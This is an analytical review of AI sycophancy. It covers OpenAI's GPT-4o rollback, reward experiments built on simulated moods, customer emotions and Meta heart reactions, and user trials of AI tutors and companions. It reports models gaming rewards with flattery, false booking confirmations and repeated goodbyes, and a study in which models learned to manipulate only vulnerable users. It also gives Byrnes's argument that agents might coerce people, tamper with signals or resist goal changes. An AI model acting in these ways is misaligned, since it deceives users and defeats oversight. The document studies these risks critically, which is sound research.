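Before OpenAI released the update, the model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not included it in these checks.

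It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. These users seemed to like it. The comparison used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and how much people used the product, so it relied partly on the same kind of signal that the update had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on such a test whether or not it had become more helpful.

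The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. The company weighed this vague unease against favourable numbers and released the model because users had liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call". That is easy to see in hindsight, but a company that cancelled every release that made a tester uneasy would also reject some good ones.

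By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when user tests look good. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and planned to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try models early and announce even small updates. These changes address the main failures, but the company described them within days of the rollback, before it could know how well they would work.

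OpenAI's plan to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction is less reassuring. It should help when flattery leads to a decision the user later regrets. But some people may stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees with them. Measuring their satisfaction for longer wouldn't reveal the problem, just as collecting distress reports for longer can't correct reports that are wrong from the start. OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities, and some may choose the one that flatters them.

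There is little good evidence on how much harm the update did. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, discusses a magazine article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It treats their stories as anecdotes and argues that such problems began before the update but became much worse because of it. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) followed a newspaper report on users who had gone into crisis after talking to a chatbot. The faulty version was fully available for only a few days, so it is hard to link any one person's crisis to it. Trials with real users are better evidence of how sycophancy affects people.

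### Who gained, and who noticed

The hospitals' measure was closer to what mattered than OpenAI's, because a lower pain rating usually meant that a patient was suffering less. Yet the treatment people used to lower pain scores did far more documented harm, so a target's closeness to welfare is not enough to make it safe. The danger of pursuing a score depends a great deal on the means available for improving it, and hospitals had an addictive drug that worked within the hour.

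Patients' pain eased and users enjoyed their conversations, at least for a while, so neither group had much reason to complain. Hospitals stood to gain a little money and a better ranking, drug companies made far more from the prescriptions, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in a chatbot that people liked using. These organizations could cause harm without wanting to if they found the favourable score more convincing than the doubts of their own staff.

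The scores did not reveal the harm in either case. In hospitals, it emerged over many years through reports of drug reactions, overdose deaths and doctors' complaints. A patient might become addicted months after leaving hospital, and her surgeon might never know. ChatGPT's flattery was visible in its replies, and enough users found it absurd that OpenAI heard about it almost at once. If the update had made the model only slightly more agreeable, fewer people would have noticed, and OpenAI might have kept the update.

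The chatbot was also quicker to fix, because OpenAI could restore the old model for everyone in about a day. Medicare took almost three years after its first decision on the pain questions to remove them from the survey, and changing the survey could not help patients who were already dependent on opioids.

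## Training experiments that use emotion as the reward

Training experiments can compare models that differ in little except the reward, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o update changed several things at once. In experiments published in 2025, the reward came from the mood of a simulated person seeking support, the mood of a simulated customer, or the heart emojis that real people gave a chatbot.

### A simulated user with a mood score

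In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to comfort people. The model had no special training in emotional support beforehand. They trained it in conversations with a user simulator, a second language model that plays a person and reports that person's feelings as a score.

Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, which it may hint at but not reveal. Every reply sets off the same steps:

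*the model replies → the simulator compares the reply with the hidden intention → it describes how the character would feel → the mood score rises or falls by up to 10 points → the character answers in that mood*

The score runs from 0 to 100. At 100 the character says thank you and goodbye, and at 0 the conversation breaks off. Otherwise it ends after at most ten turns, or eight according to the paper's appendix. If the final score is e, then

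reward = e / 100

so a conversation that ends at 80 earns 0.8.

Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable", a word usually applied to training on mathematics, where a program can check each answer. Their simulator follows a set procedure and gives reasons for each change in mood, but there is no correct mood to check the score against, and a different simulator might score the same reply differently.

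The simulator's instructions define mood as how much the character enjoys and takes part in the current conversation, so the score also doesn't measure distress in general. A simulated widower who is enjoying the chat should score highly, however bad the rest of his life is.

The team wrote 500 training scenarios around eight hidden intentions. In half of them, the character wants sympathy, a listener, praise, or agreement that he did nothing wrong. In the other half, he wants advice that works, a critical look at the problem, help in understanding other people's behaviour, or guidance in reflecting on his own. A model that soothed everyone would disappoint many of these characters, so the reward is better than a simple instruction to reduce distress.

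### From solving problems to empathy

Training raised the model's average score on a benchmark of 100 new scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2, compared with 82.4 for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended in failure, with a mood below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. The trained model's score on a mathematics test fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6, and it improved slightly at writing code.

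These gains are large, but the same simulator, running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, produced both the training reward and the benchmark scores. A model that had learned what this particular simulator rewards would do well on both. On everyday small talk, the trained model scored 62.1, well behind Gemini's 83.3. When a language model graded the conversations on five abilities, including insight and the quality of suggestions, scores also improved on all five, so the trained model probably learned more than how to score well with the simulator. However, none of these results came from conversations with people in difficulty.

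Training changed the model's style as well as its score. Wang and colleagues rated the style on a scale from −5, for replies devoted to solving the problem, to +5, for those devoted to empathy. The model started far to the problem-solving side and finished at about +4.1. Replies that responded to a user's unspoken feelings became more than eight times as common, and praise also increased.

Advice remained rare. Early in training, each piece of advice lowered users' moods by about four points, but by the end advice raised them slightly, so the model seems to have learned the useful skill of giving it at better moments. Wang and colleagues describe advice and problem analysis as "low-effort shortcuts" that the reward stops the model from exploiting. But if someone will lose her flat unless she fills in a form by Friday, offering only sympathy would be the low-effort shortcut.

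The best version of the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Versions trained without this step scored lower and tended to use stock reassurance such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone", probably because such phrases seldom upset anyone and so raise the reward slightly, with little risk, in almost any conversation. Yet one of these versions also received the highest grade for the quality of its suggestions, so it probably didn't rely only on empty reassurance. It may have offered some users a concrete plan and others a stock phrase.

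Wang and colleagues found that training with a simulated user who was harder to please produced a worse model, although such a user might be expected to discourage stock phrases. The demanding user revealed less about itself and cheered up only when a reply addressed what it wanted, while the standard user often responded well to general encouragement. The model trained on the demanding user scored lower on the ordinary benchmark (66.4) than the model trained on the standard one, and it scored lower even when both faced demanding users (44.7 compared with 59.6). Its suggestions also became worse. The researchers think that a weak model rarely pleased the demanding users, so it had few successes to learn from.

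### What happens after the conversation

Suppose the student who dreads her oral exam is a simulated user with a starting mood of 40 and a hidden intention to hear that nothing is her fault. A frank first reply about gaps in her knowledge lowers her mood by 6 points, and four kind replies then raise it by 8 points each, for a final mood of 66 and a reward of 0.66. Five reassuring replies that add 8 points each earn 0.80. If her hidden intention is instead to get advice that works, the frank conversation could easily earn the higher reward. The reward does not depend on how the exam goes in either case.

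This matters for all four ways that lowering distress can lower welfare. When reassurance leaves a real problem unattended, the score may still fall if the character knows about the problem and wants help with it. It won't fall if she hasn't noticed the problem or wants to be told there isn't one. The score is therefore least likely to fall for the people who most need someone else to raise the problem.

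Lost practice at handling difficulties doesn't affect the reward, because the harm comes when the next difficulty arrives, after the conversation has ended. Lost activity doesn't affect it either. A reply that persuades a lonely man to skip a party may please him at once, but the simulation doesn't include the party, so the reward doesn't reflect what he loses by missing it.

Altered reports are a more basic problem. We can at least ask whether a real person's better score reflects a better life, but a simulated user presumably has no life apart from the text, so the model can only change the report. Wang and colleagues found that the model wasn't raising its scores by writing longer replies, but a model could also learn that certain warm phrases raise the score. Testing it with a simulator built on a different language model would help expose such tricks, and testing it with people would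 be better.

The simulator also cannot account for unwelcome advice that later proves right, because a language model writes the character's background before each conversation, including which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's mood. A real student might be annoyed by a hard question in the evening and grateful for it the next morning.

### Pleased customers without a booking

Comfort is hard to evaluate because there is no agreed measure of whether it worked. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a system that helps a simulated customer with a task whose success can be measured, such as finding and booking a place that meets certain requirements. They could therefore compare the customer's mood with whether she got what she asked for.

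After each reply, the simulated customer shows one of seven emotions, such as satisfied, neutral or abusive. A positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The system tries several replies to the same message, and each earns an "emotion advantage":

advantage = (score of this reply − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

This comparison is sensible because some customers are annoyed whatever they are told, but it can favour a pleasing falsehood. Suppose a hotel is full. If the system tries four honest replies and all disappoint the customer, the scores are identical and the training procedure discards them. If one of the four replies wrongly confirms a booking, the scores are 1, −1, −1 and −1. The false reply then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each honest one has −0.58. The reward also covers only the customer's next message, so it would not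 include her anger when she arrives at the hotel.

Feng and colleagues trained versions of the system with this reward, a reward for completing the task, or both, and tested each version in 3,000 simulated conversations. The table starts with the version trained on human examples, including emotion labels, before any reinforcement learning. Mood is the average on the scale from −1 to 1, and errors are details that a reply left out or made up.

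| Reward | Tasks completed (Llama) | Mood (Llama) | Errors (Llama) | Tasks completed (Phi) | Mood (Phi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Task only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With Meta's Llama as the underlying model, rewarding emotion alone produced the happiest customers and the fewest completed tasks. The completion rate was almost six percentage points lower in a test of 3,000 conversations. That drop is far too large to be due to chance in the test, though a second training run might have turned out differently. The system also made more errors, as we would expect if it had learned to say pleasing things that weren't true.

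But the same reward slightly increased the number of tasks that Microsoft's Phi completed. Feng and colleagues suggest that different models exploit the reward in different ways. Customers usually like getting what they asked for, so a model can please them by doing the job better or by sounding nicer, and it is hard to predict which it will learn.

Both models completed the most tasks when the researchers combined the two rewards. For Llama, adding the emotion reward to the task reward raised task completion, improved mood and reduced errors. Emotion can therefore be a useful part of a reward when another part penalizes the system for failing at its task. Some of the benefit may come from asking more questions. In a small trial with paid volunteers, the system trained on both rewards asked for clarification in 73% of conversations, compared with 53% for the version with no emotion training.

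The volunteers also rated the combined system slightly higher, at 4.22 out of 5 compared with 4.05, and 91% said it had given them everything they needed, compared with 88%. Each system received fewer than 100 ratings, so chance could easily explain the gap in success. The volunteers never used the version trained on emotion alone, so we don't know whether real customers would have enjoyed using it.

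### Hearts from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reactions from real people. Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The researchers used a million examples of replies with and without hearts to train a reward model, a program that estimates how likely a reply is to receive a heart. Only about one reply in a thousand receives one, and the rest count as failures in the training data, even if many of them answered the question well.

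The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. The reward model's average score also predicted changes in the number of hearts users gave, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots, varying only the weight on this reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each chatbot answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

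| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The heaviest weight raised the number of hearts by 28%, but it also made the chatbot say goodbye repeatedly. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished him a fantastic day and said goodbye after every message. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The model learned to say goodbye even when no pleasant conversation had come before.

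Goodbyes are easy to spot, and a company could filter them out, but other changes were less obvious. Both chatbots trained for hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says she is unhappy, and both replies offer to listen. The ordinary chatbot's reply ends by asking what is on her mind, while the reply that the reward model scores higher tells her that tough times are temporary and lists places to get help. The list could be valuable in a crisis, but asking what is on her mind is more likely to reveal whether she is in one.

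The hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may be most affected by a chatbot's warmth and where the quality of a reply is hardest to check. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave a chatbot lower scores for rightly refusing a request.

This is a clear case of Goodhart's law. Han and colleagues changed only the weight on hearts, and the unwanted behaviour grew with it. The reward model still predicted hearts, and users did give more of them, but a heart became a weaker sign of a useful reply. At the lower weight, hearts rose 9.7% with a small loss of helpfulness and no repetitive goodbyes, so the harm depended on how heavily hearts were weighted.

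A heart isn't a distress signal, though, and the experiment didn't measure users' welfare. A user who got a cheerful goodbye instead of a question may have been no worse off. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, which the team had trained on experts' judgements, so the 16% fall shows that the chatbot moved away from what those experts liked.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. In a 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. At that rate, a company that checked 50 random conversations would find, on average, only one with a vulnerable user. Extra safety training sometimes helped,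 but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

### Paying an AI for what happens next

These experiments reward a reaction that comes within minutes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose rewarding consequences instead. They argue that today's language models depend too much on people who judge an answer before anyone has tried it. For example, an expert might approve a recipe for a cake that tastes awful. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone bake the cake and report whether it was good.

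Rewards of this kind, called grounded rewards, could come from exam results, resting heart rate, hours of sleep, or a person's report of how bad her headache is. Pleasure and pain are also on the long list of proposed rewards. An AI system would also learn over months or years, and would take a step that made things worse at first if it led to a better result. Training an AI tutor on a student's exam results would encourage it to point out gaps in her knowledge, even if that upset her.

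Silver and Sutton sketch a system whose reward combines several measurements, so that it doesn't maximize any single one. A neural network picks and combines the measurements that suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied she is, and the system adjusts the mixture. They call this bi-level optimization because the measurements serve the overall goal of satisfying her.

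Distress can also serve as an alarm. A system that detected that its behaviour was causing people concern or distress could change course. Silver and Sutton give the example of an AI told to make paperclips, a standard thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources in pursuit of a trivial goal. Signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward long before the resources ran out. This is a better use of distress than trying to lower it, because it treats distress as evidence that something may be wrong.

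Rewarding later results would address the main weakness of Tencent's mood score, but later results are harder to learn from. A student sits an exam perhaps twice a year, after hundreds of conversations, and it is difficult to tell which of them helped. Han and colleagues found a similar problem at Meta, where long-term signals such as whether users keep coming back can be much harder to model than heart reactions.

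### An agent that changes the signal

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that if signs of distress and happiness are part of the reward, an AI may score higher by coercing or altering the people it is supposed to serve so that they show less distress and more happiness. It might also exploit gaps in how the signals are defined. If the reward includes people's approval, the AI could get it by threatening their families.

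An assistant might be trained with a reward that increases when a user reports less pain from her headaches. The assistant could help her find the cause. It could also recommend stronger and stronger painkillers, persuade her that complaining makes headaches worse, or alter the app she uses to record them. All four would lower the pain she reports, and the reward gives no extra credit for finding the cause.

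Byrnes's argument assumes that future AI will have one process that learns how the world works and another that adjusts what the system wants, so that its wants predict reward more and more accurately. If the reward contains a mistake, the second process gradually teaches the system to want whatever the mistake rewards. A better planner would also be better at finding such mistakes.

Silver and Sutton answer that people can gradually correct a bad reward as they see its effects, though they accept that this offers no guarantee. This is reasonable for a system like Meta's, where the team noticed the goodbyes and could reduce the weight on hearts. The argument is weaker when the correction relies on signals the agent can influence, such as the satisfaction of a user it has flattered. Byrnes adds that a capable agent would usually resist changes to its goals because they would interfere with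 its current ones. He treats this as a strong tendency rather than a certainty, because people sometimes welcome changes in their own desires.

Another reply is to stop adjusting the system's wants before they fit the reward too closely. People similarly refuse to try cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted. An AI that cared about a user's health might likewise avoid tampering with her pain records, and so never learn how much reward this would bring. Byrnes takes this idea seriously but doesn't think it solves the problem. Stopping all such learning at a fixed time seems too crude to him, and an AI with frozen wants would have to apply them to situations its designers never considered. Its wants could also depend on accidents early in its training.

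He is more hopeful about rewards that depend partly on what the AI is thinking, although he doesn't consider them sufficient, and nobody yet knows how to build them. Most people would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a cup of tea, even if nobody would ever know, because the thought of the suffering is unpleasant. An AI whose reward depends only on visible signals has no such reason to care about distress that nobody reports.

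The experiments strongly support the mild form of Byrnes's objection. Meta's chatbot found a way to collect hearts without being more useful, and Feng and colleagues' Llama system pleased simulated customers while completing fewer of their tasks. Neither system threatened anyone or tampered with a sensor, but both could influence people only through text, and each had been trained for a narrow purpose. The more drastic form requires agents that can plan over long periods, act freely in the world, and learn in roughly the way Byrnes describes. His argument shows that such an agent would have an incentive to change the signal, but not how often it would act on that incentive.

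### What simulated users can't show

Simulations are good at showing what kind of behaviour a reward encourages. With simulated users, a researcher can run thousands of conversations in a day, repeat them with a single change, and test a reward she suspects is harmful without putting anyone at risk. It would have been indefensible for Williams, Carroll and colleagues to train a model to manipulate real vulnerable people to see whether it could.

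They are much worse at showing how that behaviour affects people. Feng and colleagues found that their paid volunteers wrote much shorter and more businesslike messages than the simulated customers did. If simulated and real people differ that much when making a booking, they may differ more when someone is frightened or ashamed. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the simulator's scores correlate with established questionnaires about relationship quality, which is somewhat reassuring. But people can feel understood in a conversation without being better off for it.

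Tencent's simulated users also begin each conversation with a fixed hidden intention. Real people often don't know what they want until they have talked for a while, and a good friend may change their minds. A ten-turn conversation also can't show whether someone who talks to a comforting chatbot every evening for six months becomes more confident or stops calling her friends.

Researchers could add a simulated next day, in which the student takes her exam or misses it and then reports how she feels. The reward would then reflect effects beyond that evening. But a language model would also generate the student's report, based only on what its training data suggest usually happens to such people. The model being trained would learn to push people if the simulation assumed that avoidance does lasting damage, or to soothe them if it assumed that relief does no harm. Researchers have to follow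 real people to find out which assumption is right, and for whom.

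## Trials of AI systems with real users

In randomized trials, people have used AI tutors, advisers and companions for periods ranging from ten minutes to two school years. Most trials changed how much effort a task took or how agreeable a conversation was. Few measured distress, and only those can directly test whether lowering it leaves people worse off. The others are still relevant because effort and criticism are often unpleasant, so a system that minimized distress might spare people both.

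### Practice with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a trial in Turkey in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised maths with one of two chatbots or with no AI. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve a problem on request, while GPT Tutor gave hints that teachers had designed.

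Grades during practice were 48% higher with GPT Base than with no AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but the improvement in practice did not produce a similar improvement in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues found that students tried to use GPT Base as a crutch, a clear case of lost practice. The main results are grades, so they aren't direct evidence about distress. A student who copied an answer may have felt relieved or just bored.

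GPT Base removed what psychologists call a desirable difficulty, a challenge that makes practice slower or more error-prone but improves what the learner can do later. For example, a student who tries to recall a formula before looking it up will make more mistakes than one who rereads her notes, but will usually remember it better a month later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) connects the Turkish result to research in which active work on a problem led to longer-lasting learning than passive study.

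Many difficulties are not desirable. A student who can't start a problem learns little from staring at it, and illegible handwriting on the board only wastes her time. Desirable difficulty refers to mental effort, not unpleasantness, so a tutor can try to make hard work pleasant without making it easy.

### Ten minutes of help

Even a short session with an AI assistant can make people do worse without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people in total. In one, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had each solution and would give it at once. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and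 skipped 11%.

Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers, so more people with weak maths stayed in the AI group. A larger trial avoided the problem by testing everyone beforehand. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the assistant did, in case losing any kind of help disrupted people's work. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the comparison group 77%. The difference in skipping (10% compared with 7%) could easily have been due to chance.

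The results differed by how people said they had used the assistant:

| Participants in the larger trial | Number | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Used it mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used it for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

These groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, so a difference in initial skill probably doesn't explain the pattern. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task to begin with. Nobody's pay depended on getting problems right. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat skipping as a measure of persistence, but it doesn't show whether people gave up because they were frustrated or because they wanted to finish.

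Two other trials suggest that the loss can be larger or last longer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. In the other trial, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming tool with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI, and did not finish the work significantly faster.

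AI systems can also harm people other than the user. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports on a draft study in which teachers relied on AI and taught less well as a result. The decline was worst among teachers who were already weaker, and their students scored lower on final exams. A survey of whether the teachers found their work easier would not have detected these effects.

### AI that helped people learn

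Other trials found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI, and most of that group used ordinary ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had studied without it averaged 56.3%, and those who had been allowed to use it averaged 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, just small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

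Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, but nobody broke them a week later.

The students with AI rated the work as more enjoyable, at about 5.8 out of 10 versus 5.2, though this difference was also on the edge of statistical significance. If it is real, the same tool made studying more pleasant and more effective. One reason may be that the students had a fixed amount of time. AI saved them some writing, and they used that time to read and search. Most of those who used it asked for explanations, and only 9% mainly had it do the work for them. That group handed in better essays on the first day than students without AI, but had lost the advantage a week later, when they had to write without AI.

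Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (margin of error 0.08 to 0.29). Many of these experiments used AI that researchers had adapted for teaching, so the average isn't a good guide to how ordinary chatbots affect learning.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarizes several of the successes. Physics students at Harvard learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-run class, as measured by a test straight afterwards. In eleven Ghanaian schools, two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. In five British schools, students did at least as well when an AI drafted a human tutor's messages as when the tutor wrote them alone.

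In a two-year trial, randomly chosen year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools practised maths on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo that asked guiding questions and withheld answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from the same practice without AI. The typical student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts.

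Withholding answers protected learning in Turkey, but it can't help a student who never asks for help. Students in the Tennessee trial may have stayed away because they were shy about revealing what they didn't know, or because they couldn't put it into words. The trial doesn't show that they stayed away because the questions were annoying.

A task can feel easier without harming later performance. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which adults solved a workplace problem with or without AI, then answered follow-up questions alone. AI made the task feel less difficult, and those who had used it did no worse on the follow-up questions. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI did modestly better. The questions came immediately after the task, so the experiment can't show whether participants had acquired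 a lasting skill, but the result is evidence against the idea that any reduction in effort is harmful.

The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that AI harms learning when it does people's thinking for them and helps when it gives them more to think about. The Turkish trial is the best evidence for this because it compared a chatbot that gave away solutions with one that didn't. In most of the other trials, people decided how to use the AI.

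### Advice that takes the user's side

An AI adviser can also spare people the unpleasant thought that they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 American adults to recall a real conflict, such as one in which they had excluded someone, and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

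People whose chatbot took their side were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. A company that trained its model on such ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to repair a relationship.

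The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 adds another experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. Participants imagined being in a dispute where most readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Sycophantic replies had similar effects whether participants thought the advice came from a person or an AI. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

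The main weakness is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the difference could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. A later experiment with 1,099 people found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more than one with a neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues anticipated criticism of the missing neutral group and argue that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. If so, a neutral chatbot might have much the same effect as a flattering one.

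It is also unclear how much harm comes from not apologizing. In the imagined disputes, there was a consensus that the user was at fault. In the real ones, the researchers heard only one side, and someone who refuses to apologize to a friend who mistreats her may be doing the right thing. The researchers measured people's intentions but did not follow the friendships or measure distress, although the ratings probably show fairly well which conversation people found more pleasant.

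### Three weeks of agreement

The new experiment on blame is one of the studies that come closest to testing the effects of prolonged comfort. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which agreement might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

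People felt better and more understood after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the other two. But over the three weeks, its users were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with real people than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they didn't spend less time with others. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

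Ibrahim and colleagues think effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this difference between the groups appeared to account for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomized which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so something else could have caused both changes. The fall in satisfaction was also small, at a fifth of a point, and the researchers had planned to treat that measure as exploratory.

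The three chatbots did not differ in their effect on general emotional wellbeing, so being cheered up 12 times did not make people happier or unhappier overall. Three weeks may be too short for people to feel the consequences of an unwise decision they were encouraged to make.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality would thus not protect most of them from flattery.

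### Companions and loneliness

Loneliness is a form of distress, so trials of AI companions test the effect of relieving distress more directly than trials of tutors do. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which chatbots eased loneliness, sometimes after brief use, and one that suggests they can help prevent suicide. If a chatbot keeps a desperate person alive for one night, it doesn't matter whether she missed some practice at coping.

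Fang's team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Loneliness fell very slightly across the whole sample, but so did the time people spent socializing. Every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes.

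The differences between versions were also tiny. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those who used voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4. Those who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The heaviest users ended the study lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on ChatGPT, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for users' starting levels. This result attracted the most attention, but the researchers did not randomize how long people talked. Someone whose partner had just left would probably talk to ChatGPT more and become lonelier even if the talking did no harm.

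Comparing a companion with another pastime avoids this problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

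### Better moods, same month

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of immediate relief and later distress. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made the AI warmer and more inclined to form a relationship, or colder and more formal, by adjusting its internal activity. They measured people's mood before and after each conversation, and their depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing at the start and end of the month.

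The warmer models left people in a better mood than the colder ones, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but the benefit faded over the weeks. By the end of the month, the estimated difference in emotional health between the two groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, so anything more than a very small average effect over that period is very unlikely. Loneliness and social contact didn't clearly differ either.

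The team also randomly assigned people to talk about either their feelings or British politics. After a month, those who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The conversations about feelings may not have hurt them, because they were in about the same state as people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. Those people came from the same pool but weren't randomly assigned to the separate study. If the comparison is sound, talking about feelings did no damage but took up time that people could have spent on a more interesting subject.

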